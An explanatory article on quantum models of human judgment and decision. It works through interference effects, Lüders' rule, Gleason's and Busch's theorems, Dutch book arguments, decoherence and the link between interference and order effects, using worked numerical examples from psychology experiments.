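# When decisions under uncertainty need quantum probability, and when interference cannot arise

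## What does it mean for decisions to interfere?

Quantum cognition is a field of psychology that uses the probability rules of quantum theory to describe how people judge and choose. Its models use only the part of quantum theory that turns a description of a system into probabilities, and the system is a person about to answer a question. Researchers adopted these rules because people's answers sometimes seem to break the ordinary rules of probability. In the disjunction effect, for example, fewer people take a second bet when they don't know the outcome of the first than when they know they won it or know they lost it. The rate in the unknown case therefore cannot be any average of the rates in the two known cases. Researchers in the field call such a gap "interference", the physics term for what happens when two waves overlap.

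The idea of applying quantum notions to the mind goes back to Niels Bohr, though accounts differ on how far he took it. Yukalov and Sornette (2013), in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*, credit him with the view that deliberating between actions resembles interference between quantum states. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) is more modest. Bohr encountered complementarity, the notion that two descriptions can exclude each other while both remain necessary, through the psychologist Edgar Rubin and more indirectly through William James. He was sure it mattered outside physics, but he never worked that out in detail, and for a long time nobody else did either. Diederik Aerts and his group took the first steps in the early 1990s, and Robert Bordley, Andrei Khrennikov and Harald Atmanspacher followed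 with their own models between 1998 and 2002. An early paper in this line, *Brain as quantum-like computer*, proposed a "mental interference experiment" to test whether people's answers to two questions obey the classical formula linking them. In 2006 Jerome Busemeyer, Zheng Wang and James Townsend suggested that the disjunction effect was interference of this sort. According to Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, work on actual data spread after a 2009 special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*.

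None of this implies that quantum physics plays a special role in the brain. Pothos and Busemeyer state that no current model in the field relies on a quantum brain, and Tull and Ozawa (2026) add in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that the quantum description may emerge from an entirely classical system such as a neural network. According to the encyclopedia, if a psychologist sorts the states of a classical brain into coarse mental categories that fit the brain's dynamics badly, the mental states can show quantum-looking features even though every neuron behaves classically. Quantum models of decision therefore don't depend on whether proposals such as Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's, which look for quantum states inside neurons, are correct.

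### The law of total probability

Take two questions. Question A has the answers $A_1$ and $A_2$, and question B has the answers $B_1$ and $B_2$. In classical probability, the kind that schools teach, events are sets of possible cases, and a single list of cases covers both questions at once. The law of total probability is then

$$P(B_1) = P(A_1)\,P(B_1|A_1) + P(A_2)\,P(B_1|A_2),$$

where $P(B_1|A_1)$ is the probability of $B_1$ given $A_1$. The proof takes two lines. Every case has either $A_1$ or $A_2$ and never both, so the cases with $B_1$ split into two groups that do not overlap, and $P(B_1) = P(A_1 \text{ and } B_1) + P(A_2 \text{ and } B_1)$. By the definition of conditional probability, $P(A_1 \text{ and } B_1) = P(A_1)P(B_1|A_1)$, and the same holds for $A_2$.

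Suppose rain is forecast on 40 per cent of days, and a commuter carries an umbrella on 90 per cent of those days and on 20 per cent of the others. Over the whole year the commuter carries it on $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$ of days. However often rain is forecast, the yearly figure must fall between 20 and 90 per cent, because it is a weighted average of the two. This is the part of the law that matters most for psychology, because an experimenter who does not know the weights can still check whether the overall figure lies between the two conditional ones.

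The proof assumes that everyone has an answer to A, even if nobody asks them. It also applies only to one list of cases with one set of probabilities, so it does not cover a comparison between people who have just answered A and people who have not.

### States, answers and what answering does

A quantum model replaces the list of cases with a Hilbert space, a vector space with lengths and angles. Two dimensions are enough here, so we can picture the vectors as arrows drawn from one point on a flat sheet of paper, except that their coordinates may be complex numbers. A complex number has a size and a phase, the angle that gives its direction.

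The person's state before the question is an arrow $\psi$ of length 1. Each answer to a question corresponds to a direction, or in larger spaces to a whole subspace, and the answers to one question stand at right angles to each other. To every answer belongs a projector, the operation that drops an arrow perpendicularly onto the answer's subspace. For question A the projectors are $P_{A_1}$ and $P_{A_2}$, and together they recover the whole arrow: $P_{A_1}\psi + P_{A_2}\psi = \psi$. A question that works this way is a projective measurement. (A wider class, the POVMs or positive operator-valued measures, drops the requirement that answers be projectors.)

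Probabilities come from the Born rule, which bears the name of the physicist Max Born. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto it:

$$P(A_1) = \|P_{A_1}\psi\|^2.$$

The probabilities of $A_1$ and $A_2$ add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem, since the two projections are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is $\psi$. Gleason's theorem of 1957 bears on why we should square the length rather than use some other function of it.

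Answering a question also changes the state. If the person answers $A_1$, the model discards the part of $\psi$ that lies outside the $A_1$ subspace and stretches what remains back to length 1:

$$\psi \;\to\; \frac{P_{A_1}\psi}{\|P_{A_1}\psi\|}.$$

Under Lüders' rule, anyone who is asked the same question again immediately gives the same answer with certainty. Gerhart Lüders published the rule in 1951, though *Whose Projection Postulate?* (2024) points out that Paul Dirac had already stated it. Lüders wanted a measurement to change a system's state no more than the information gained justifies. His extreme case, in Kirkpatrick's *Translation of G. Lüders' Über die Zustandsänderung durch den Meßprozeß*, was a measurement with only one possible result. It reveals nothing, so it should leave the system unchanged, which an earlier rule by John von Neumann did not guarantee. Kirkpatrick comments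 that neither rule is simply the true one, because the right choice depends on how the measuring device interacts with the system. Lüders' rule is therefore a modelling assumption when applied to decisions, and nobody has shown that answering a survey question changes a mind in exactly this minimal way.

### Two paths to one answer

The person answers $A_1$ with probability $\|P_{A_1}\psi\|^2$. Lüders' rule then gives the new state, and the Born rule gives the probability of $B_1$ in that state. When we multiply the two probabilities, the rescaling in Lüders' rule cancels, so the probability of answering $A_1$ and then $B_1$ is $p_1 = \|P_{B_1}P_{A_1}\psi\|^2$. Similarly, the probability of answering $A_2$ and then $B_1$ is $p_2 = \|P_{B_1}P_{A_2}\psi\|^2$. If the experimenter asks A first, the total probability of $B_1$ is $p_1 + p_2$, as in the classical law.

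Now let the experimenter ask only B. Since $\psi$ is the sum of its two A-projections,

$$P(B_1) = \|P_{B_1}P_{A_1}\psi + P_{B_1}P_{A_2}\psi\|^2.$$

The model adds the two arrows first and squares afterwards. When $B_1$ is a single direction, each of the two arrows amounts to one complex number along that direction. Physicists call such a number an amplitude, and the squared size of the sum of two amplitudes is

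$$P(B_1) = p_1 + p_2 + 2\sqrt{p_1 p_2}\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their phases. The last piece is the interference term. If $\theta$ is zero the amplitudes reinforce each other and the term is as large as it can be. At 90 degrees the term vanishes, and at 180 degrees the amplitudes work against each other and the term is negative. It can never exceed $2\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ in either direction, so a path with probability zero cannot interfere with anything. The formula also holds when $B_1$ is a larger subspace, with $\cos\theta$ then measuring how far the two projected arrows line up.

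The same formula governs the double-slit experiment, which Richard Feynman explained in *Quantum Behavior*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. He starts with a gun that fires bullets at a wall with two holes, and a movable box behind the wall that counts how many arrive at each place. With both holes open, the count at any place is the sum of the counts with one hole open at a time. Water waves from the two holes instead reinforce each other where crest meets crest and cancel where crest meets trough, so their combined intensity is $I_1 + I_2 + 2\sqrt{I_1I_2}\cos\delta$, where $\delta$ is their phase difference.

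Electrons arrive one at a time in whole lumps, as bullets do, but their arrivals form the same pattern as the waves. In some places, fewer electrons land with both holes open than with only one. Where the two amplitudes are equal and in step, four times as many land as with one hole open, which is twice the sum of the two single-hole counts. Feynman then put a lamp behind the wall, so that each passing electron scatters a flash of light near one hole or the other. The pattern becomes the sum of the two single-hole patterns, and the stripes return when the lamp is turned off. If the lamp is so dim that some electrons pass without a flash, only those electrons form stripes.

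In a quantum model of decision, question A corresponds to the pair of holes, and asking it corresponds to turning on the lamp. In *Theoretical and empirical reasons for considering the application of quantum probability theory*, Busemeyer and Trueblood draw this parallel for a gambler who does not know how the first bet went. Winning and losing are the two paths, and telling the gambler the result is like turning on the lamp. They call the further step to an undecided mental state a speculation. The parallel is weak in one respect, because Feynman's argument against hidden machinery inside the electron assumes that opening or closing the other hole does not change the machinery. We can't assume the same of people, since a question or a piece of news can change what they think about next by ordinary means.

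### A worked example

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be arrows of length 1 at right angles, one for each answer to A. Let the state lie exactly halfway between them,

$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1 + a_2),$$

and let the arrow for $B_1$ be that same halfway arrow. The arrow for $B_2$ is then $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1 - a_2)$. A state such as $\psi$, a sum of several possibilities with definite phases between them, is a superposition.

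If the experimenter asks only B, the state already lies along $B_1$, so the person answers $B_1$ with probability 1. If the experimenter asks A first, the person answers $A_1$ or $A_2$ with probability 1/2 each, and the state moves to $a_1$ or $a_2$. Both are at 45 degrees to $B_1$, so the chance of $B_1$ is now 1/2 whichever answer the person gave to A. Each path to $B_1$ therefore has probability $p_1 = p_2 = 1/4$, the two sum to 1/2, and the interference term is $1 - 1/2 = +1/2$. The two-path formula gives the same value, since both amplitudes equal 1/2, $\cos\theta$ is 1, and $2\sqrt{1/4 \times 1/4} = 1/2$. For $B_2$ the amplitudes are $+1/2$ and $-1/2$. They cancel when the experimenter asks only B, so the interference term is $0 - 1/2 = -1/2$.

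The example also shows where the classical proof fails. Busemeyer and Trueblood trace the law of total probability to a rule about sets, that the cases with $B_1$ divide into those with $A_1$ and those with $A_2$. Subspaces do not obey this rule. The line for $B_1$ meets the lines for $A_1$ and $A_2$ only at the origin, so no state on the $B_1$ line belongs to either answer to A, and a person in such a state has no answer to A for the question to reveal.

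Now suppose that half the people in a group are in state $a_1$ and the other half in state $a_2$, and the experimenter cannot tell who is in which. In this mixture, each person has a definite answer to A, and the only uncertainty is which answer it is. If the experimenter asks only B, each person answers $B_1$ with probability 1/2, so the share for $B_1$ is 1/2. If the experimenter asks A first, each person gives the answer they already had and their state does not change, so the share for $B_1$ is again 1/2 and the interference term is zero.

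Question A cannot tell the mixture from the superposition, because both give 50 per cent for each answer. A density operator, a matrix that can describe either sort of state, shows the difference:

$$\rho_{\text{sup}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the probabilities of $A_1$ and $A_2$. The off-diagonal entries contain the relative phase between $A_1$ and $A_2$. In this example, the probability of $B_1$ is 1/2 plus the real part of an off-diagonal entry. When the experimenter asks A and ignores the answer, Lüders' rule sets the off-diagonal entries to zero and leaves the diagonal unchanged, which turns the superposition into the mixture.

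There is a range of cases between the two. If the state is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1 + e^{i\varphi}a_2)$, where $\varphi$ is the phase between the possibilities, the probability of $B_1$ on its own is $\tfrac12(1+\cos\varphi)$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose every member of a group is in such a superposition, but the phases vary evenly over the full circle from person to person. The cosines then average to zero, and the group's answers to A and B match those of the mixture. The members of a population may therefore lack settled views on A even if a survey finds no interference.

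### The term in a model and the effect in data

The interference term is a quantity inside a quantum model, equal to the probability of an answer minus the sum of the probabilities of reaching it through each intermediate possibility. *Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024) uses the same sign, with positive terms called constructive interference and negative ones destructive. Some authors subtract the other way round. Busemeyer and Trueblood, for example, report a gap of +0.14 in an experiment on ambiguous figures where the answer was less frequent when the question was asked on its own. An interference effect is a pattern in people's answers and can be defined without a model. Tull and Ozawa define it by comparing a condition where people answer only B with one where they answer A and then B, and the analyst ignores their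 answers to A. If the share of some answer to B differs between the conditions, A interferes with B. They warn against confusing this with interference between superposed states.

Busemeyer and Trueblood describe an experiment in which twenty-six undergraduates looked at pictures of faces. On some trials they first sorted a face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy" and then chose whether to attack or withdraw, and on other trials they only chose. They sorted narrow faces as "good" 17 per cent of the time and then attacked in 41 per cent of those cases. They sorted them as "bad" 83 per cent of the time and then attacked in 63 per cent of those cases. The law of total probability gives an overall attack rate of $0.17 \times 0.41 + 0.83 \times 0.63 \approx 0.59$, but when they only had to choose, they attacked 69 per cent of the time. Changing the weights on "good" and "bad" can't produce that rate,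 since 69 per cent is above both 41 and 63.

A two-dimensional quantum model can fit this gap. The gap of about 0.10 requires $\cos\theta \approx 0.26$, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. The model also requires the two conditional probabilities of attacking to add up to 1, since they are the squared coordinates of one arrow of length 1, and 0.41 and 0.63 nearly do. But the angle is calculated from the same gap it is used to explain. The model does rule out some gaps, because $\cos\theta$ cannot exceed 1. It fails on the data for wide faces from the same line of experiments, where Tull and Ozawa report that no angle fits.

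Classical models can also show the effect if answering can change the person. Tull and Ozawa give one with three memory states: blank, "good" and "bad". Everyone starts with a blank memory and, in that state, attacks with probability 0.69. Sorting the face moves the memory to "good" with probability 0.17 or "bad" with probability 0.83, and the person then attacks with probability 0.41 or 0.63 respectively. The model reproduces every figure in the experiment without a superposition or a phase. The law of total probability holds within each condition, and the gap appears only when comparing people with blank memories to people who have just made a judgement. The model explains little, however, because the same construction fits any such pair of tables, including those for the wide faces.

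The effect does exclude the models Tull and Ozawa call Bayesian, in which an answer reveals something about the person's state without changing it. In such a model, asking A and ignoring the reply does not change the probabilities of the answers to B.

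## What does Gleason's theorem settle?

The Born rule makes the probability of an answer the squared length of the state's projection onto it. In 1957 the mathematician Andrew Gleason showed that this rule has almost no competitors. His theorem concerns functions that give a probability $v(P)$ to every projector $P$ on a Hilbert space, and hence to every subspace. Busch (2003), in *Quantum states and generalized observables*, lists the conditions:

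- $v(P)$ always lies between 0 and 1.
- $v(I) = 1$, where $I$ is the projector onto the whole space.
- $v(P + Q + \dots) = v(P) + v(Q) + \dots$ whenever the subspaces stand at right angles to one another.

If the space has at least three dimensions, every such function has the form

$$v(P) = \mathrm{Tr}(\rho P)$$

for exactly one density operator $\rho$. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When $\rho$ describes a single arrow $\psi$, the formula reduces to $\|P\psi\|^2$, and when $\rho$ describes a mixture, it averages such squares. The conditions mention neither arrows nor squares, so the squaring is a result of the theorem.

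### The other answers on offer

Writing the probability as $v(P)$ assumes that it depends only on the projector $P$, so an answer has the same probability whatever the other possible answers are. Physicists call this assumption non-contextuality.

Gleason's theorem excludes, for example, a rule that replaces the squares in the Born rule with fourth powers and divides by the total so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let the state lie equally close to all three. If a question has these three arrows as its answers, the rule gives each a probability of 1/3. Now suppose a second question keeps $e_1$ but replaces the other two answers with the directions of $e_2 + e_3$ and $e_2 - e_3$, which span the same plane. The squared projections are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so the fourth powers are 1/9, 4/9 and 0, and the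 probability of $e_1$ drops to 1/5 even though neither the state nor $e_1$ has changed. Under the Born rule, it stays at 1/3.

Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, gives an even simpler rule that violates non-contextuality, the "equal rule", under which each of $N$ answers has probability $1/N$. The probabilities for any one question add up to 1, but an answer's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the only other answer is split in two. Zhang also shows that additivity does not follow from non-contextuality. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the rule $(\mathrm{Tr}\,P/d)^2$ does not depend on context and gives the whole space probability 1, but in two dimensions it gives each of two opposite answers 1/4, for a total of 1/2. Additivity is therefore a separate assumption about probability, so Gleason did not derive probability from geometry alone.

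People may not satisfy these conditions. Choice frequencies are automatically additive within a question, because the number of diners who chose pasta or salad is the number who chose pasta plus the number who chose salad. But they can still violate non-contextuality, since some diners may give up the meat dish once the menu lists a second vegetarian dish. Judged probabilities may not even be additive. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, describe "unpacking effects", in which people rate an event as less probable than the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Quantum modellers explain these by supposing that people evaluate incompatible questions one after another, a case that Gleason's conditions do not cover. Anyone who bases a psychological model on the theorem therefore has to check that an answer keeps its probability when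 its alternatives change.

### Why two dimensions are not enough

In a plane, each direction has only one other at right angles to it, so the answer $e_1$ determines the other answer, and non-contextuality excludes nothing. The function $v$ only has to give each pair of perpendicular answers two numbers that add up to 1.

The fourth-power rule does this. For an answer at an angle $\theta$ to the state, it gives

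$$v = \frac{\cos^4\theta}{\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta},$$

which is 0.9 at 30 degrees, where the Born rule gives 0.75. No density operator can produce these numbers. The fourth-power rule gives the direction of $\psi$ itself probability 1, and the only density operator that does so is the one for $\psi$, which gives 0.75 at 30 degrees.

In two dimensions, an assignment can even give every answer a probability of 0 or 1. The answers in a two-dimensional complex space can be represented as points on a sphere, with opposite answers at opposite points. Assigning 1 to one point of each opposite pair and 0 to the other satisfies all the conditions, and a person described this way already has an answer to every question. Gleason's theorem rules this out in three or more dimensions, because every assignment must then have the form $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho P)$, which is strictly between 0 and 1 for some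 projectors.

Many published decision models use a plane, including the standard textbook illustrations and the model of the face experiment in the previous section. Pothos and colleagues describe memory models with three, four and five dimensions, but they use a plane to explain the field's best-known model, and call that picture a caricature of a larger one. If the plane is the whole model, the theorem does not apply and squaring is a modelling choice. If the plane is part of a larger space, the theorem applies, but the modeller must accept additive probabilities for every subspace of that space, most of which match no question that anyone has asked.

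Even in three dimensions, an experiment with too few questions can have probabilities that no density operator gives. Suppose it has only two questions, each with three answers and none in common. Any two lists of probabilities then satisfy the theorem's conditions, including the pair that makes $a_1$ certain for one question and $b_1$ certain for the other. No density operator gives that pair, because $a_1$ and $b_1$ are different directions. The theorem relies on the infinitely many overlapping questions in a Hilbert space, whereas a psychology experiment asks only a few.

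### Busch's extension to unsharp answers

Paul Busch extended Gleason's result to two dimensions by assigning probabilities to effects as well as projectors. An effect is an operator whose average lies between 0 and 1 in every state, and a POVM is a set of effects that add up to $I$. Every projector is an effect, and so is $\tfrac12 P + \tfrac12 Q$ for any two projectors $P$ and $Q$, even incompatible ones. This effect represents the answer "yes" when an experimenter tosses a fair coin, asks question $P$ on heads and question $Q$ on tails, and records only whether the answer was yes.

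Busch imposes Gleason's conditions on all effects, and the formula $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho E)$ then follows in every dimension. According to *Quantum probability rule* (2013), textbooks rarely include a derivation of Gleason's theorem, doubtless because his proof is so complex. Busch's proof takes half a page:

1. Cut an effect $E$ into $n$ equal parts. By additivity $v(E) = n\,v(E/n)$, so $v$ scales with any fraction.
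2. A larger effect never has a smaller value. Any real factor $\alpha$ can therefore be squeezed between fractions just below and just above it, which gives $v(\alpha E) = \alpha\, v(E)$.
3. Scaling extends $v$ to all positive operators. Every self-adjoint operator is a difference of two positive ones, so $v$ extends to those as well and is linear.
4. A linear function of a matrix is a weighted sum of its entries, which we can write as $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho E)$. Since $v$ is never negative and $v(I) = 1$, $\rho$ must be a density operator.

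The fourth-power rule now fails because it gives one effect two probabilities. Let $P$ and $Q$ be answers at 30 degrees on either side of $\psi$, and use the fair coin to choose which one to test. The rule gives each the value 0.9, so the procedure should yield "yes" 90 per cent of the time. But its effect, $\tfrac12P + \tfrac12Q$, is the same operator as three quarters of the projector onto $\psi$ plus one quarter of the projector onto the opposite answer, which gives $\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 0.75$. The Born rule gives 0.75 both ways. The assignments of 0 and 1 fail for the same reason as the fourth-power rule.

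Busch's conditions are a stronger assumption than Gleason's. An experimenter can realise the same operator by tossing a coin to choose between two questions, or by asking a single question and recording "yes" for some of the replies at random. Busch's conditions require people to produce the same share of yeses in both procedures. Experimenters could test this directly, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect it of people. Unsharp answers also generally lack the repeatability that projective ones have under Lüders' rule, so *A Gleason-type theorem for any dimension based on a gambling formulation* (2016) describes POVMs as imperfect observations. Pothos and colleagues say it remains a challenge to understand when POVMs suit human judgments and when projective measurements do.

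### Does the theorem make decisions quantum?

Yukalov and Sornette build their theory of decisions on Gleason's theorem. In their comment on interference, they take the theorem to show that the probability of a proposition is "uniquely given" by the trace formula. They repeat the point in *Positive operator-valued measures in quantum decision theory* (2015) and *Quantum probability and quantum decision making* (2016). They conclude that a theory of decisions should follow the general theory of quantum measurement instead of inventing a model for each experiment, and they derive their conditions for interference from it.

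However, the theorem fixes only the form of the rule. It allows every density operator, and each gives a different set of probabilities. A psychologist who accepts the formula still has to find $\rho$, including the phases that determine the sign and size of any interference, and decide how the subspaces for one question's answers are oriented relative to those for another's.

The theorem also assumes that events are subspaces. If all of a person's questions are compatible, any classical distribution over the answers already has the form $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho P)$ with a diagonal $\rho$. The formula therefore fits a classical decision maker too, so the theorem cannot show that anyone needs the quantum description.

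Blutner and beim Graben (2013) try to supply the missing premise. They treat a psychological test as a function that turns the state before the test into the state after it. Under very general conditions, they argue, the properties that such tests can detect form an orthomodular lattice, a system of "and", "or" and "not" in which the usual distributive law may fail. They then use Gleason's theorem to argue for the "conceptual necessity" of quantum probabilities. But an orthomodular lattice need not consist of the subspaces of a Hilbert space. The ordinary algebra of sets is also an orthomodular lattice, and it carries classical probabilities. Applying Gleason's theorem therefore requires further assumptions that exclude the classical case, and those assumptions are the ones in dispute.

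Yukalov and Sornette's construction also fits the theorem less well than their wording suggests. In their 2016 paper, the space for a question has one dimension per answer, so a yes-or-no question has a two-dimensional space, which Gleason's theorem does not cover. Combining two such questions gives four dimensions, where the theorem does apply. For choices under uncertainty, their 2015 paper represents each prospect by an operator that need not be a projector, and requires these operators to add up to the identity, as in a POVM. With two actions and two unknown circumstances, they cannot, because there are only two operators, each covering a single direction, and the space has four dimensions. The probabilities may still add up to 1 for particular states, but requiring this restricts the decision maker's state, and neither Gleason's theorem nor Busch's implies that restriction.

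Gleason's theorem does not by itself settle the probabilities of successive answers. Yukalov and Sornette accept the trace formula but deny that Lüders' rule gives a conditional probability, while Pothos, Busemeyer and their colleagues use both. When each answer is a single direction, Lüders' rule makes the probability of $A_1$ after $B_1$ equal to that of $B_1$ after $A_1$, whereas classical conditional probabilities need not be symmetric. Yukalov and Sornette also say that the rule gives only 0 or 1 for commuting events, which is true if both questions divide the space into the same single directions. For two compatible questions whose answers are larger subspaces, the rule gives the ordinary conditional probability.

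Gleason's theorem leads to Lüders' rule only with an extra assumption. Suppose that after the answer $B_1$, every finer answer contained in $B_1$ has its old probability divided by $P(B_1)$. By the theorem, the new probabilities must again come from a density operator, and only the one in Lüders' rule fits. Experiments are needed to test whether answering a question changes a person's probabilities in this way.

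### Bets and the rationality of quantum judgments

A separate question is whether someone who judges by quantum rules is irrational. The usual test is whether the person would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. Suppose a person pays $pS$ for a ticket that is worth $S$ if $a$ happens, pays $qS$ for a similar ticket on $b$, and sells a ticket on "$a$ or $b$" for $rS$. If $a$ and $b$ exclude each other, the payouts cancel and the person gains $(r - p - q)S$ whatever happens. Unless $r = p + q$, an opponent can guarantee the person a loss by choosing which side of the bets to take.

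This is the additivity condition in Gleason's theorem, so betting can justify it, but betting does not by itself justify non-contextuality. Someone who prices bets by Zhang's equal rule is safe from a sure loss within each question, and if only one question is asked, bets on the others are void. *A Gleason-type theorem for any dimension based on a gambling formulation* derives a Gleason-type theorem from rules for gambling, in any dimension including two.

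In *The rational status of quantum cognition*, Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) use the Dutch book argument without Gleason's theorem. They take subspaces, squared lengths and Lüders' rule as axioms, and check that the resulting probabilities meet the conditions for safe betting. Their main case is the conjunction fallacy. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, people judged "feminist and bank teller" more probable than "bank teller".

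A quantum model allows this if people consider feminism first. Suppose the feminist direction is 20 degrees from the state, and the bank-teller direction is 60 degrees beyond it, 80 degrees from the state. The probability of "bank teller" alone is $\cos^2 80° \approx 0.03$. The probability of "feminist" and then "bank teller" is $\cos^2 20° \times \cos^2 60° \approx 0.22$.

Suppose someone with these probabilities buys a one-dollar ticket on "feminist and bank teller" for 22 cents and sells one on "bank teller" for 3 cents. Whenever the ticket they bought pays out, so does the one they sold, so they lose at least 19 cents. Pothos and colleagues reply that "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" in the context of feminism are different questions. If so, the conjunction can be true while "bank teller" on its own is false, and the person then gains 81 cents. The loss is therefore no longer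 certain.

The defence works when asking about something actually changes it. In one of their examples, a baby called Eve sleeps on her front 90 per cent of the time, but wakes and rolls about if her parents check on her. "Front at ten and back at eleven" can then be more probable than "back at eleven" with no earlier check. Linda's job is different because, as Steven Sloman remarked to them, something like a registry settles whether a person is a bank teller. They concede that betting on the conjunction is an error in her case, though perhaps the error is to treat a question with a fixed answer as if the answer depended on context.

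They also tested whether people treat it that way, in an online experiment with 1,838 participants. Each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. Some saw that question alone on the screen, and others saw it with the questions about feminism and the conjunction. The typical estimate was about 9 in the first group and about 11 in the second. The difference was statistically significant but small (p = 0.043, d = 0.17), and they call the result only suggestive. If the same projector represents "bank teller" on both screens, the state must differ between them, because under Gleason's theorem a projector has only one probability in a given state.

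*What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* (2021) limits the protection from sure loss to people who bet only on a restricted set of events, such as the four combinations of answers to A and B, and refuse to add a bet on B alone. Within such a set, for a fixed order of questions, the probabilities obey the law of total probability. Classical bettors can protect themselves in the same way, by treating a question in a new context as a new question. Pothos and colleagues accept this, but claim that the quantum model prescribes how the two versions of a question are related, whereas a classical model has to add the relation afterwards.

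## When must interference vanish in a quantum model?

The two-path formula applies to a question with two answers and a state given by a single arrow. To find out when interference is impossible, we need a version for any number of answers and any density operator.

Let question A have answers $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and let the same symbols stand for their projectors. Let $B$ be the projector for one answer to another question. The projectors for A add up to the identity, so we can insert their sum on both sides of $B$ without changing anything:

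$$P(B) = \mathrm{Tr}(\rho B) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_i B A_j).$$

Under Lüders' rule, the terms with $i = j$ are the probabilities $p_i$ of answering $A_i$ and then $B$. Their sum is the total probability of $B$ when the experimenter asks A first. Everything else is the interference term:

$$q(B) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_i B A_j).$$

For two answers and a single arrow, this reduces to $2\sqrt{p_1p_2}\cos\theta$.

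### Three ways to get zero

If $B$ commutes with every $A_i$, each term can be rewritten to contain the product $A_iA_j$, which is zero because different answers to one question are orthogonal. The interference term is therefore zero in every state, which is why Pothos and Busemeyer say that quantum and classical probability agree about compatible questions. The converse also holds. If $q(B)$ is zero in every state, the sum of all the operators $A_iBA_j$ with $i \neq j$ must be zero. That leaves $B = \sum_i A_iBA_i$, and an operator of this form commutes with every $A_i$. So interference vanishes in every state only when the questions are compatible.

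Interference can also vanish because of the state. A trace stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_iBA_j) = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\rho A_iB)$. The operator $A_j\rho A_i$ is the off-diagonal part of the density operator that links $A_i$ with $A_j$, which physicists call coherence. If a state has no coherence between the answers to A, interference vanishes for every later question. Examples are a person who has already settled on $A_1$ and the mixture described earlier, whose members have each settled on an answer.

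Some mixtures still produce interference. Suppose three quarters of a group are in the state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1+a_2)$ and one quarter are in $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1-a_2)$. If $B$ is the direction halfway between $a_1$ and $a_2$, then 75 per cent of the group answer $B$ when asked only about $B$, but 50 per cent do when asked A first. The interference term is +0.25, half of what it would be if everyone were in the first state.

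Finally, the interference terms can cancel by coincidence. Let $A$ have three answers, let the state be $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(a_1+a_2+a_3)$, and let $B$ be the direction $\tfrac13(2a_1+2a_2-a_3)$. The amplitudes along the three paths are $\tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3}$, $\tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3\sqrt3}$. The path probabilities are therefore 4/27, 4/27 and 1/27, which add up to 1/3. Adding the amplitudes and then squaring also gives 1/3, because the interference term between the paths through $a_1$ and $a_2$ is 8/27, and the term between each of those paths and the path through $a_3$ is −4/27.

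We can complete the question with two more answers by putting the minus sign on $a_1$ or $a_2$ instead, and neither of those shows interference either. But the questions are incompatible. In the state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(a_1+a_2-a_3)$, which gives the same probabilities for the answers to A, the probability of $B$ is 25/27 instead of 1/3. A psychologist who finds no interference in one group therefore can't conclude that the two questions are compatible.

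### Decoherence

In physics, coherence disappears when something else carries a trace of which answer holds. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is easy to put into a model of a person. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two states of memory, and let the whole state be

$$\sqrt{w_1}\,a_1\otimes m_1 + \sqrt{w_2}\,a_2\otimes m_2,$$

where $\otimes$ joins the person's opinion to their memory and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probabilities of the answers to A. If question B concerns only the opinion, the interference term becomes

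$$q(B) = 2\sqrt{p_1p_2}\;|\langle m_1|m_2\rangle|\cos\theta.$$

The new factor is the overlap between the two memory states. It is 1 if memory is the same in both cases and 0 if the memory states are at right angles, meaning that memory records the answer perfectly. In between, some interference remains, as in Feynman's experiment with the lamp turned down. A person who has silently made up their mind about A thus shows no interference, even if nobody asked. Averaging over people with random phases also removes interference, as Cheon and Takahashi (2010) point out in *Interference and inequality in quantum decision theory*.

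This lets the modeller explain interference by saying that people were undecided about A, and its absence by saying that they had silently decided. The explanation is testable only if something other than the choice rates, such as a memory test or the instructions, indicates which people had decided.

### Why interference implies an order effect

Let question B have answers $B_1,\dots,B_m$. Their projectors add up to the identity, so the interference terms add up to

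$$\sum_k q(B_k) = \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_iA_j) = 0.$$

Interference only moves probability between answers. For a yes-or-no question, whatever "yes" gains, "no" loses.

Now suppose that there is no order effect, so that $P(A_i \text{ then } B) = P(B \text{ then } A_i)$ for every $i$. Add up both sides over $i$. The left side becomes the total probability of $B$ after A. The right side becomes $P(B)$, since anyone who answers $B$ goes on to give some answer to A. The two are equal, so there is no interference. Hence an interference effect always comes with an order effect. The proof never mentions projectors, and Tull and Ozawa show that the result holds for every instrument, classical or quantum. If we keep track of the differences, we also get the size:

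$$P(B) - \sum_i p_i = \sum_i \big[P(B \text{ then } A_i) - P(A_i \text{ then } B)\big].$$

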